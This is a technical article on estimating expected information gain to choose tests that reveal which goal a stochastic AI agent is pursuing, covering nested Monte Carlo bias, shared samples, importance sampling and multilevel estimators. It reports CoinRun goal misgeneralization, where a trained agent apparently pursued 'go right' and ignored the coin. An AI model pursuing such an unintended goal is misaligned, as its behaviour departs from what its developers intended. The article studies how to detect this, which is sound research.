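# Estimating expected information gain from finite rollouts of stochastic agent policies

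## Goals, tests, rollouts and the quantity to be estimated

Expected information gain (EIG) is the average amount by which an experiment's result will reduce uncertainty about an unknown quantity. Statisticians use it as a score to choose among experiments before running any of them. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, connect the current popularity of information-based scores to a 1956 paper by Dennis Lindley. When the unknown quantity is an artificial agent's goal, an experiment is a situation in which someone could watch the agent act. EIG then usually has to be estimated by simulation because the exact calculation takes too long.

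In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent learned to run right and take the coin, which is fully consistent with both the goal "get the coin" and the goal "go right".

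Now suppose a tester has a few hundred possible levels and time to watch one more run. Another level with the coin at the right-hand end is useless, since both goals predict the same run. A level with the coin somewhere else might settle the matter. Langosco and colleagues tried this with coins in random places, and the agent generally ignored them and ran to the end of the level. (*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the result with the coin in the middle.)

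That result did not rule out another candidate goal, because an agent heading for the end wall would have made the same runs. To separate "go right" from "go to the wall", Langosco and colleagues needed another level, with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached that wall 114 times and went through every time. So a test that is decisive for one pair of goals can give no information about another pair.

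Several reward functions may make the same behaviour optimal in one environment. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an experimenter who is free to choose further environments can remove this ambiguity with a small number of experiments, except for the part that no experiment can resolve. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes the optimal behaviour, and every behaviour is optimal for an agent whose reward is the same in every state.

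### Terms

A *goal hypothesis* $g$ is a candidate for what the agent is trying to achieve. It is either one of $K$ listed goals or a point in a continuous space of reward functions, which assign a number to each state the agent might reach. A *test* $d$ (a "design" in the experimental design literature) is a situation or environment in which the tester could observe the agent.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The tester doesn't know the real agent's policy but can predict one for an agent with each candidate goal. From here on, "policy" means a predicted policy. A *rollout* is one simulated run of a policy in a test, and it produces a trajectory of states and actions.

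The *outcome*, $y$, is what the tester records from a run. It can be the whole trajectory or a summary with a few possible values, such as whether the agent took the coin. A summary can lose information about the goal and can never add any, but there are usually too many whole trajectories to sum over. With four possible actions and twenty steps, for example, there are about a trillion action sequences.

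### Expected information gain

The tester starts with a prior $p(g)$, the probability of each goal before the test. The policies supply $p(y \mid g,d)$, the probability of each outcome if the agent has goal $g$. After the run, Bayes' rule gives the updated probability of each goal:

$$p(g \mid y,d) = \frac{p(g)\,p(y \mid g,d)}{p(y \mid d)}, \qquad p(y \mid d) = \sum_{g'} p(g')\,p(y \mid g',d).$$

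The denominator is the probability of the outcome, averaged over all the goals the agent might have. Most of the difficulty of estimating EIG comes from this term.

Entropy measures how uncertain the tester is. For listed goals it is $H[p(g)] = -\sum_g p(g)\log p(g)$, which is zero when one goal is certain and $\log K$ when all $K$ are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, give the EIG in two equal forms. One is the expected fall in entropy:

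$$\mathrm{EIG}(d) = H[p(g)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid d)}\big[H[p(g \mid y,d)]\big].$$

The other is an average log ratio:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(d) = \mathbb{E}_{p(g)\,p(y \mid g,d)}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid g,d)}{p(y \mid d)}\right].$$

The two forms agree because Bayes' rule makes $p(g \mid y,d)/p(g)$ equal to $p(y \mid g,d)/p(y \mid d)$. To estimate the log-ratio form by simulation, we draw a goal from the prior, run a rollout with that goal's policy, divide the outcome's probability under that goal by its overall probability, take the logarithm, and average over many repeats. Both forms equal the mutual information between goal and outcome, a standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

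With $K$ listed goals the EIG is also a measure of how far apart the goals' predictions lie. Write $\pi_k$ for the prior probability of goal $k$ and $p_k$ for the outcome distribution it predicts. Then

$$\mathrm{EIG}(d) = H\Big[\sum_k \pi_k p_k\Big] - \sum_k \pi_k H[p_k],$$

which is the weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence of the $K$ predictions. Martins, Aguiar and Figueiredo (2008), in *Nonextensive Generalizations of the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, point out two ways to read it. Taken literally, it is the entropy of the blended prediction minus the average entropy of the separate ones. It is also the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (the expected log ratio between two distributions) from each goal's prediction to the blend. If every goal predicts the same thing, the blend is identical to each part and the EIG is zero.

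There is a ceiling too. The entropy that remains after the test cannot be negative, so the test cannot remove more entropy than the prior had, and the prior had at most $\log K$. That is 0.693 nats for two goals and 2.303 for ten. *On the Entropy of General Mixture Distributions* (2026) proves the same limit for outcomes that vary continuously, whatever the shape of their distributions. A test reaches the ceiling only if its outcome always identifies the goal. (For goals in a continuous space there is no $\log K$ to stop at.)

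Researchers in other fields already rank experiments this way. *Optimal experiment design for model selection in biochemical networks* uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between rival models' predictions to choose measurements. Daunizeau, Preuschoff and colleagues (2011), in *Optimizing Experimental Design for Comparing Models of Brain Function*, justify using the divergence because it gives upper and lower bounds on the probability of picking the wrong model after the experiment. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, score candidate driving environments by mutual information with the reward function that a designer intends.

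Instead of using EIG, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment where a policy built on current beliefs would lose the most reward compared with an optimal one. They argue that learning the rewards of states no good policy visits wastes the budget. This is a fair objection to EIG if the aim is to copy the agent's competence, but it has less force if a tester wants to know the goal itself, particularly since states that go unvisited today may matter in some environment outside the set.

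### Three tests with known answers

The table gives three tests for distinguishing two equally likely goals, each simple enough that its EIG can be worked out by hand. It also gives the probability that the tester's best guess at the goal after one run is wrong.

| Test | Outcome probabilities under goal 1 | Outcome probabilities under goal 2 | EIG (nats) | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.368 | 10% |
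| B | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.082 | 30% |
| C | ten outcomes, 0.1 each | ten outcomes, 0.1 each | 0 | 50% |

In test A, the tester's beliefs start with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Either outcome moves them to 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy by 0.368 nats, to 0.325. The log-ratio form gives the same number. Each outcome has an overall probability of 0.5, so the log ratio is $\log(0.9/0.5) = 0.588$ nine times in ten and $\log(0.1/0.5) = -1.609$ one time in ten, which averages to 0.368.

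Test B's EIG is less than a quarter of test A's, although B looks only somewhat weaker. A tester would need seven independent observations in test B to expect more information than from one observation in test A (six give an expected 0.350 nats, and seven give 0.385).

The EIG also depends on the tester's current beliefs. Once a first run of test A has moved them to 0.9 and 0.1, a second run has an EIG of only 0.146 nats. The EIG is an average over outcomes and is never negative, but a single outcome can increase the entropy. If the second run contradicts the first, the beliefs return to even odds and the entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.693 nats.

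Test C is included because its outcome is very unpredictable but carries no information about the goal. Unpredictability is easy to mistake for information. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) describes a small gridworld (a board of squares on which an agent moves) with a "jail" square that the agent can never leave. All actions in jail are equally good, so the predicted agent picks among them at random whatever the unknown rewards are, and the EIG of starting there is zero. An earlier method, which scores starting squares by the entropy of the predicted actions, started every demonstration in the jail.

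A real test can look decisive but have an EIG close to test B's. The standard trained agent in *CoinRun* (2023) took the coin in 59.13% of levels, apparently while just heading right, because coins are often on the way. A baseline agent took it in 55.50%. Suppose a real coin-seeker would take the coin in 90% of those levels, and the tester records only whether the agent took it. Then the EIG is about 0.066 nats, a little below test B's. Recording the path, or choosing levels where the coin is well off the route to the right, would give a higher EIG.

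### Where the predicted behaviour comes from

All of this takes $p(y \mid g,d)$ for granted, and a goal on its own doesn't determine a probability for each action. One common way to fill the gap is the *Boltzmann-rational* policy, which Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write as

$$\pi_g(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta\,Q_g(s,a'))}.$$

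Here $Q_g(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect under goal $g$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. The number $\beta$ sets how closely the agent follows those values. It acts at random when $\beta = 0$ and approaches optimal behaviour as $\beta$ grows. When $\beta > 0$, better actions are more likely, so the agent is more likely to make mistakes that lose little reward than mistakes that lose a lot.

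The choice of $\beta$ matters a good deal. Imagine a single decision between two actions, where each goal favours a different action by the same margin $\Delta$ in $Q$. If $\beta\Delta$ is about 2.20, the agent takes its preferred action 90% of the time, and that is test A. If $\beta\Delta$ is about 0.85 it does so 70% of the time, and that is test B. A tester who assumes too high a $\beta$ will therefore credit a test with information that it won't deliver. Bajgar and colleagues take $\beta$ as known, which they describe as usual in this literature. (A fixed $\beta$ also makes the scale of the rewards visible. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so the claim that scale never shows in behaviour holds for perfectly optimal agents and fails for Boltzmann-rational ones.)

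A tester could instead assume that the probability of a whole trajectory rises exponentially with its total reward, or could train a fresh agent on each candidate goal and use the probabilities of the trajectories it produces. The second option is probably the most faithful for a trained agent, but Langosco and colleagues call it intractable in practice.

Whichever model the tester picks, a policy is *readable* if the tester can compute its action probabilities. The Boltzmann-rational policy in a small gridworld is readable because the tester can look up the $Q$ values and apply the formula. For other policies, the tester can only sample actions by running the policy.

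Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found that when an agent reasons before it moves, its action probabilities can't be read directly from the language model's next-token probabilities. Once the model has written out its reasoning, the probability of the action it names is nearly 1. The uncertainty was in the reasoning, since a different sample of reasoning might have led to a different move. Computing the true action probability would require summing over every possible chain of reasoning. Arghal and colleagues instead counted how often the agent took each action, over 10 trajectories on each of 300 grids.

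If the policy is readable, the tester knows the numerator of the log ratio exactly and may need to estimate only the overall probability $p(y \mid d)$. If the tester can only sample the policy, they must estimate both from rollouts.

### Counting the rollouts

A study of realistic size might use 10 goal hypotheses, 200 candidate tests, and 50 rollouts for each pairing of a goal with a test. That requires 10 × 200 × 50 = 100,000 simulated rollouts before the tester first observes the real agent, more than thirty times the 3,000 trajectories that Arghal and colleagues collected on their main set of grids.

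The tester needs policies before running any rollouts. $Q_g$ depends on the environment as well as the goal, so 10 goals and 200 tests require 2,000 policies. Computing a policy is quick on a small board, but the computation grows fast with board size, and in a game like CoinRun a policy is a neural network that someone has to train. The agent in *CoinRun* took 200 million timesteps of training on 100,000 levels. Such a network can play many levels, so ten goals might need ten training runs rather than 2,000, but that is still two billion timesteps. If a rollout lasts 500 steps, the 100,000 rollouts add only 50 million more. For a language model agent, most of the computation goes into the rollouts instead, because the tester can state each goal in the prompt without any training, but the model has to generate text for every rollout.

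With fifty rollouts per pair, an estimated probability of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.065, which is not small compared with the 0.2 by which test B differs from a worthless test on each side. More rollouts reduce this noise, but the usual estimates of EIG are also biased, meaning wrong on average, and the bias can change which test ranks highest.

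## The nested Monte Carlo estimator and the source of its bias

The most direct way to estimate EIG is to simulate its log-ratio form. *Nested Monte Carlo* does this with one sampling loop inside another: the outer loop simulates outcomes, and the inner loop estimates how probable each outcome is overall. For one test $d$ the steps are:

1. Draw a goal $g_0$ from the prior.
2. Run a rollout with that goal's policy and record the outcome $y$.
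3. Draw $M$ fresh goals from the prior, compute the probability of $y$ under each, and average. This average is the estimate of $p(y \mid d)$.
4. Divide $p(y \mid g_0,d)$ by the average and take the logarithm.
5. Do all of this $N$ times and average the $N$ logarithms.

Written as a formula, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{EIG}}(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\log p(y_n \mid g_{n,0},d) - \log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y_n \mid g_{n,m},d)\right)\right].$$

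The $N$ outcomes are the outer samples, and the $M$ goals drawn for each outcome are its inner samples.

In *Simulation-based optimal Bayesian experimental design for nonlinear systems*, Huan and Marzouk (2011) credit the estimator to a 2003 paper by K. J. Ryan on material fatigue experiments. By their account, Ryan concluded that the estimator would have to become a hundred times more efficient just to distinguish between the only about ten designs listed. Computers have improved since, and the method is still in use. In *Prediction-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Design of Physical Experiments Informed by Computer Models*, Zhu and Hainy (2026) chose it over newer methods that train an approximating model.

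Only the second step runs a rollout, so a test takes $N$ rollouts. The third step takes $N \times M$ probability calculations, each of which computes how probable a recorded outcome is under another goal's policy. The tester therefore has to be able to read the policies' probabilities. If the goals come from a short list, the tester can sum over all of them and skip the inner sampling, so nested Monte Carlo is mainly for goals in a continuous space. There the third step can take a lot of computation, because each newly drawn goal needs a new policy.

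Tests A, B and C are useful here because we can work out the errors of nested sampling on them exactly. Each has only two goals, so nobody would need nested sampling for them.

### Why the estimate is too high on average

Suppose the agent in test A has goal 1 and produces the outcome that goal 1 makes 90% likely. The outcome's overall probability is 0.5, so the correct log ratio is 0.588. If three of four sampled inner goals are goal 1, the inner average is 0.7 and the log ratio is 0.251, which is 0.336 too low. If only one of the four is goal 1, the inner average is 0.3 and the log ratio is 1.099, which is 0.511 too high. The two draws are equally likely, and their averages miss the true 0.5 by the same amount in opposite directions, but the overestimate is larger than the underestimate because the logarithm is steeper at small values.

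This is an example of Jensen's inequality. For a curve that bends downward, such as the logarithm, the average of the curve's values is below the curve's value at the average. The inner average is correct on average, so its logarithm is too low on average. The estimator subtracts that logarithm, so its estimate of the information gain is too high on average. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2018) proves that this error persists even with infinitely many outer samples if $M$ is fixed. Adding rollouts with the same $M$ reduces the variance of the estimate but not its bias.

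A second-order expansion gives the size of the error. Write $p$ for $p(y \mid d)$ and $\hat p$ for the inner average. Then

$$\log \hat p \approx \log p + \frac{\hat p - p}{p} - \frac{(\hat p - p)^2}{2p^2}.$$

The middle term averages to zero. In the last term, the average of $(\hat p - p)^2$ is the variance of an average of $M$ independent draws, which is the variance across goals of $p(y \mid g,d)$ divided by $M$. Averaging over outcomes gives

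$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{X}{2M}, \qquad X = \mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid d)}\left[\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p(g)}\big[p(y \mid g,d)\big]}{p(y \mid d)^2}\right].$$

$X$ measures how much the probability of a typical outcome varies across goals. In test A the two goals give each outcome a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, so the variance is 0.16. Dividing by $0.5^2$ gives $X = 0.64$ and a bias of about $0.32/M$. In test B the variance is 0.04, $X$ is 0.16, and the bias is about $0.08/M$. In test C the inner average is exactly 0.1 whichever goals are sampled, so the estimate is always zero.

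The table compares the formula with the exact bias, which we can find by summing over every possible set of inner goals.

| Inner samples $M$ | Test A, exact bias | Test A, $0.32/M$ | Test B, exact bias | Test B, $0.08/M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.511 | 0.320 | 0.087 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.255 | 0.160 | 0.044 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.081 | 0.064 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

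With one inner sample, the estimate for test A averages 0.879 nats, which is more than any test of two goals can provide. The formula is too optimistic at small $M$, especially for test A, because it is accurate only when the inner average is close to its true value.

A very informative test always has a large $X$. If we simulate goals and outcomes together, the ratio $p(y \mid g,d)/p(y \mid d)$ averages exactly $1 + X$. EIG is the average logarithm of the same ratio, so by Jensen's inequality it is at most $\log(1+X)$, and $X$ is therefore at least $e^{\mathrm{EIG}} - 1$. This is tolerable with $K$ listed goals, where $X$ can't exceed $K - 1$, but $X$ has no limit in a continuous space. *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains* (Goda, Hironaka and Iwamoto, 2019) studies a drug-dosing experiment with an EIG of about 10.7 nats. $X$ is then at least 44,000, and reducing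 the bias to 0.01 nats with plain nested sampling would take over two million inner samples for every outcome.

If the bias were the same for every test, it wouldn't affect the choice between them. Ryan suggested that it might be roughly constant across designs, according to Coons and Huan (2025) in *A Multi-fidelity Estimator of the Expected Information Gain*. That may hold for designs that differ only slightly, but it fails for tests A, B and C. The review by Huan and colleagues includes another counterexample, a problem with four unknown parameters and a known answer. The bias was largest for the designs that determined the parameters most precisely, and it hid which design was best.

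### When the estimate is infinite

Suppose that in a test, each of ten equally likely goals leads to an outcome that no other goal can produce. The true EIG is then at its maximum, $\ln 10 \approx 2.303$ nats. The simulated outcome has nonzero probability only under the goal that produced it, so if none of the $M$ inner goals is that goal, the inner average is zero and the log ratio is infinite.

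With $M = 50$ this happens to an outcome with probability $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. That sounds rare, but with 1,000 outer samples about five outcomes will be affected, and a single one makes the whole estimate infinite. The chance of avoiding it is under 1%. Raising $M$ to 110 brings the chance of an infinite estimate down to about 1%. Strictly speaking the bias is still infinite, since the bad event has some probability at any $M$, and the $X/(2M)$ formula gives no warning of this. ($X$ is just 9 here.)

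A Boltzmann-rational policy gives every action some probability, so the inner average is never zero, but it can be small enough to inflate the estimate. Suppose an agent with the right goal takes a certain 20-step path almost surely, while an agent with any other goal would take each step with probability 0.01. The wrong goals then give the path a probability of $10^{-40}$, and an outcome contributes 92 nats to the average if none of its inner samples is the right goal. With ten goals and $M = 50$, such outcomes alone would raise the estimate by about 0.47 nats on average. Most small runs would contain none of them, so the tester would see a stable estimate with an occasional large jump.

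Long trajectories also cause a numerical problem. At 200 steps the same path has a probability of $10^{-400}$, which ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. Goda and colleagues warn about this underflow because the software then takes the logarithm of zero and returns an error. Summing the logarithms of the action probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities avoids the error, but the longer path still turns the 92-nat outliers into 921-nat outliers.

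### Dividing the budget between outer and inner samples

The outer samples control the noise and the inner samples control the bias. Rainforth and colleagues show that the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias, shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{M^2}$$

when the function applied to the inner average is smooth enough. If the total number of inner evaluations is $T = NM$, the best policy in the long run is to make $N$ proportional to $M^2$. The mean squared error then falls as $T^{-2/3}$, compared with $T^{-1}$ for ordinary Monte Carlo. To cut the typical error to a tenth, a tester needs 100 times the budget with ordinary Monte Carlo and 1,000 times the budget with the nested kind.

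Their proof requires the function's slope and curvature to stay bounded. The logarithm's are unbounded near zero, so the guarantee doesn't cover tests like the perfectly separating one. The rates do seem to hold where the inner average stays well away from zero. Rainforth and colleagues checked them on a problem with a logarithm and a known answer, and the measured errors followed the predicted rates. When they held $M$ fixed and increased only $N$, the estimate settled on a wrong value.

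The rates say how $N$ and $M$ should grow but leave open where to start. For that we need the constants. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the true log ratio from one outcome to the next. The mean squared error is then roughly $\sigma^2/N + X^2/(4M^2)$, and for a fixed $T$ it is smallest at

$$M = \left(\frac{X^2\,T}{2\sigma^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

For test A, $\sigma^2$ is 0.434. With a budget of $T = 10{,}000$, the formula gives $M \approx 17$, which leaves 588 outer samples. The table compares this split with three others that use the same budget.

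| Outer samples $N$ | Inner samples $M$ | Bias (nats) | Standard error (nats) | Typical total error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 | 0.255 | 0.015 | 0.256 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.036 | 0.023 | 0.042 |
| 588 | 17 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.003 | 0.066 | 0.066 |

Too few inner samples cause far more error than too many. The first row is misleading because its small standard error makes it look like the most reliable of the four. Repeating that estimate would give around 0.62 nats each time, but the true value is 0.368. If $p(y \mid d)$ were known, 10,000 outcomes would give a typical error of 0.0066 nats, about a fifth of the error of the best nested split.

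The best $M$ for test B, which has a smaller $X$, is about 9, so no single split is ideal for a whole set of tests. The long-run rule is also not a good guide at every budget. In an example from Rainforth and colleagues, the best split was near $N = M$ for a budget of 1,000. At ten million, it was still only about 16,000 outer samples with 630 inner samples each, whereas setting $N = T^{2/3}$ would have given 46,000 with 215 each.

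The nested estimator runs a separate inner loop for every outcome. When the outcome is a summary with $C$ possible values, Rainforth and colleagues avoid the nesting by drawing $N$ goals once and computing the probability of each value under each goal. They average these probabilities to get the blended prediction, then take its entropy and subtract the average entropy of the separate predictions. The mean squared error then falls at the ordinary Monte Carlo rate. A second-order expansion like the one above gives a downward bias of about $X/(2N)$, which is small because the whole budget goes into $N$. They tested this estimator on a psychology experiment about choosing between money now and more money later. With a budget of 10,000 samples, its estimates were visibly much steadier than the nested ones.

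With a policy simulator, the tester needs the exact probability of each summary, which can be hard to compute. A readable policy gives the probability of a trajectory, but finding the probability that the agent takes the coin requires adding up the probabilities of all the trajectories in which it does. This is feasible in a small gridworld but not in CoinRun.

### Using the same goals in both loops

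When the goals are continuous, computing a policy for each new goal usually takes up most of the computation in the third step. The best split for test A requires drawing 588 goals for the outer loop and nearly 10,000 more for the inner loops. A continuous problem of similar difficulty would therefore require computing more than 10,500 policies for one test.

Most of that work is avoidable. Draw $S$ goals, compute their policies, and run one rollout with each. Then, for the outcome $y_i$ that goal $g_i$ produced, estimate the overall probability from the other $S-1$ goals:

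$$\hat p_{-i}(y_i) = \frac{1}{S-1}\sum_{j \ne i} p(y_i \mid g_j,d).$$

With $S = 588$ this takes 588 policies and 588 rollouts. Each outcome now has 587 inner samples instead of 17, so in a problem with test A's constants the bias drops to about 0.0005 nats. The price is some 345,000 probability calculations, which are cheap if the outcomes are short and the policies are quick to evaluate. (Sharing goals does make the $S$ terms depend on each other, but to a first approximation this adds no noise. A goal that makes some outcomes more likely must make others less likely, and over many outcomes its effects cancel.)

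The average for $y_i$ must exclude the goal $g_i$ that generated it, because $g_i$ is not independent of $y_i$ and probably makes $y_i$ more likely than a typical goal would. The other $S-1$ goals had no influence on $y_i$, so they are equivalent to fresh draws, and the formula $X/(2M)$ applies with $M = S-1$.

With listed goals, the tester should leave out only the *draw* that generated the outcome and keep any other draws that happen to be the same goal. Dropping every copy of the true goal in test A would compare the true goal with the other goal alone, and the estimate would converge to 1.758 nats, two and a half times the ceiling.

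Huan and Marzouk also share one set of samples between the loops, but they keep the sample that generated the data in the inner average. This rules out infinite values but introduces an error in the opposite direction. On a simple nonlinear model, they found that the combined bias with 1,000 inner samples was about 0.5% of the EIG, similar in size to the bias with separate samples. With 10,000, it was at least ten times smaller. These results are reassuring for a model with one unknown parameter and a smooth response, but they are weaker evidence about long trajectories, where a randomly drawn goal may give the recorded path almost no probability.

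### Better inner samples

The inner loop wastes most of its effort when few goals drawn from the prior could have produced the outcome. *Importance sampling* draws the inner goals from a different distribution, the proposal $q(g \mid y)$, which favours goals that fit the outcome, and then corrects for having done so:

$$\hat p(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{p(y \mid g_m,d)\,p(g_m)}{q(g_m \mid y)}.$$

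The average is still an unbiased estimate of $p(y \mid d)$ for any proposal that gives nonzero probability to every goal possible under the prior. If the proposal were exactly the updated distribution $p(g \mid y,d)$, every term in the sum would equal $p(y \mid d)$ and one inner sample would be enough, but a tester who could compute that distribution wouldn't need to estimate $p(y \mid d)$.

An approximate proposal can still greatly reduce the bias. In test A, suppose the proposal picks the better-fitting goal 80% of the time, where the prior picks it 50% of the time and an exact proposal would pick it 90% of the time. The terms in the sum are then 0.5625 and 0.25 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. The constant $X$ falls from 0.64 to 0.0625, and the bias falls by a factor of ten. A proposal that picks the better-fitting goal only 20% of the time is worse than sampling from the prior, because it raises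 $X$ to about 3.1.

Huan and colleagues describe three ways of building a proposal for continuous parameters. Beck and colleagues find the most probable parameter value given the outcome and fit a bell curve around it, using the curvature of the distribution there (a Laplace approximation). Englezou and colleagues centre the curve on the value that generated the outcome, which avoids the search. Feng and Marzouk avoid derivatives and build each proposal from inner samples already drawn for earlier outcomes. All three methods reduce the constants in the error but leave its rate at $T^{-2/3}$.

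The first two methods require second derivatives of the log probability of an outcome with respect to the goal. For a policy simulator, that means knowing how the action probabilities change when the rewards change slightly. In a small gridworld the tester can calculate this along with the $Q$ values. If the policy is a network trained separately for each goal, the only way to find out may be to train more networks. A bell curve is also a doubtful fit for goals. After watching an agent run right and take a coin, a tester's beliefs may have one peak around "get the coin" and another around "go right", and a proposal centred on one peak will almost never sample the other. Huan and colleagues warn that the Gaussian version can become unstable when the true distribution is far from Gaussian. Feng and Marzouk's approach seems the better match for readable policies, since it uses only probabilities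 that the tester has already computed. (It is also possible to train a model to make the proposals.)

### Multilevel Monte Carlo

Importance sampling makes each inner sample more useful. Multilevel Monte Carlo changes how many outcomes get a large inner loop and, unlike importance sampling, restores the ordinary Monte Carlo convergence rate.

Let $P_\ell$ be the log ratio for one outcome computed with $M_\ell = M_0 2^\ell$ inner goals, so that the inner loop doubles in size from each level to the next. The estimate we want is the average of $P_L$ for some high level $L$, where the bias is small and each outcome is expensive. That average equals a cheap one plus a series of corrections:

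$$\mathbb{E}[P_L] = \mathbb{E}[P_0] + \mathbb{E}[P_1 - P_0] + \mathbb{E}[P_2 - P_1] + \dots + \mathbb{E}[P_L - P_{L-1}].$$

This sum telescopes, so every term except $\mathbb{E}[P_L]$ cancels. In test A, level 0 uses one inner goal and gives an average of 0.879. The first three corrections are −0.255, −0.148 and −0.062, which bring the average down to 0.414, and further corrections take it towards the true value of 0.368.

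The identity helps because the corrections are much less noisy than the log ratios themselves, provided that both parts of a correction use the same outcome and the same inner goals. Goda and colleagues split the $M_\ell$ inner goals into two halves, $a$ and $b$, and compute

$$Z_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \hat p^{(a)} + \log \hat p^{(b)}\right] - \log \hat p,$$

where $\hat p$ is the average over all $M_\ell$ goals. Since $\hat p$ is exactly midway between the two half-averages, an error that raises one half and lowers the other largely cancels. What remains depends on the square of the difference between the halves. Its variance therefore falls by a factor of about four each time the inner loop doubles, while the cost of each outcome only doubles.

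With the best allocation, each level needs about 70% as much computation as the level below it, so the total is a few times the computation for level 0, however many levels there are. To reach a typical error of $\varepsilon$, the multilevel version needs computation proportional to $\varepsilon^{-2}$, compared with $\varepsilon^{-3}$ for nested Monte Carlo.

Goda and colleagues compared the computation needed by the multilevel and nested estimators at $\varepsilon = 0.0005$ nats. On a linear model with a known answer, the multilevel estimator reduced computation by a factor of more than 380. The factor was a little over 50 when the experiment consisted of ten repeated measurements, and about 30 for each of three blood-sampling schedules in the drug-dosing experiment. Both estimators used Laplace-based importance sampling throughout, so these reductions are in addition to any from importance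 sampling.

These trials used much finer accuracy than a choice between tests usually requires. The best two blood-sampling schedules differ by 0.11 nats, and tests A and B differ by 0.286. The two formulas for computation imply that the reduction factor is inversely proportional to $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the factors of 380, 50 and 30 would become roughly 19, 2.5 and 1.5. Multilevel sampling may therefore save little in an ordinary choice, but it is worthwhile when a tester has to separate nearly equal tests, or when $X$ is so large that even a rough answer needs thousands of inner goals.

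Like the plain estimator, this one requires a policy whose action probabilities can be read. The tester must be able to keep drawing goals, each with its own policy. Goda and colleagues' proof also assumes that the log ratio has finite moments when the goal and the outcome come from separate draws. That condition fails if some goal gives zero probability to an outcome that another goal can produce. A Boltzmann-rational policy satisfies it for trajectories of limited length, but a policy that always takes the single best action generally doesn't.

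### Borrowing from a cheap model

Sometimes the expensive part is the simulator, and a faster and cruder one is available. Replacing the good simulator with the crude one would add an unknown error. Coons and Huan use both in a way that avoids this. With one cheap model, their estimate has the form

$$\tilde U = \hat U_0(z_0) + \alpha\left[\hat U_1(z_1^*) - \hat U_1(z_1)\right].$$

Here $\hat U_0$ is the accurate model's nested estimate on a small set of random inputs $z_0$. The bracket compares the fast model's estimates on two sets of inputs, one of which can be the same small set and the other a much larger one. If the fast model's estimate is higher on the small set than on the large one, the small set probably gives high estimates by chance, and the formula corrects the accurate model's estimate accordingly. The bracket averages to zero, so the fast model's errors don't bias the result.

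The variance reduction depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the log ratios that the two models produce from the same inputs. If the faster model took no compute, the variance would fall to $1 - \rho^2$ of its original value, which is about a tenth at $\rho = 0.95$ and about half at $\rho = 0.7$.

On a simple benchmark, Coons and Huan cut the variance by a factor of 6 to 8 for the same budget, and by 17 to 23 when the models shared inner samples. In a larger example, they chose where to put a pressure probe in a turbulent flow. A run took about 30 minutes with the best flow solver and 2 seconds with the coarsest. The measured variance fell by a factor of 61 to 70 on average over all probe positions, and by 94 to 233 at the best position. With ordinary nested Monte Carlo, the noise had been large compared with the differences between the leading positions.

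Reducing the variance does not change the inner-loop bias. In the flow problem, both estimators used 136 inner samples for the good model and had the same bias. Lower variance therefore changes the best split of the budget between outer and inner samples. With test A's 588 outer and 17 inner samples, a twentyfold cut in variance would lower the standard error to about 0.006 nats but leave a bias of 0.020 nats, so the next improvement would have to come from a larger $M$.

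For agent policies, the faster, less accurate model could be a planner that stops early, a coarser version of the board, or a smaller network. It has to take the same goals as input as the accurate one, and the tester has to be able to run both from the same random numbers. Coons and Huan's derivation also requires that the noise can be recovered from the outcome it produced. This is possible for a pressure reading with added noise, but not for an agent choosing among four actions, since many random numbers lead to the same choice. The method can probably do without this condition, because they use it to rewrite the probability of an outcome in terms of the noise, and a readable policy gives that probability directly.

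Keeping the two models correlated may be harder. Two agents that start from the same random numbers will follow the same path only until their policies first pick different actions. After that they are in different states, and on a long trajectory their rollouts may soon be only weakly correlated.

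## Scoring whole trajectories under every candidate goal

If the candidate goals form a short list and every policy is readable, the tester can compute the overall probability of an outcome instead of estimating it by sampling. This removes the inner loop of nested Monte Carlo and the bias it causes. The noise from running a finite number of rollouts remains, but there are ways to reduce it that take little compute.

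### The likelihood of a trajectory

The probability that an agent with goal $g$ produces the trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)$ is

$$p(\tau \mid g,d) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_g(a_t \mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t).$$

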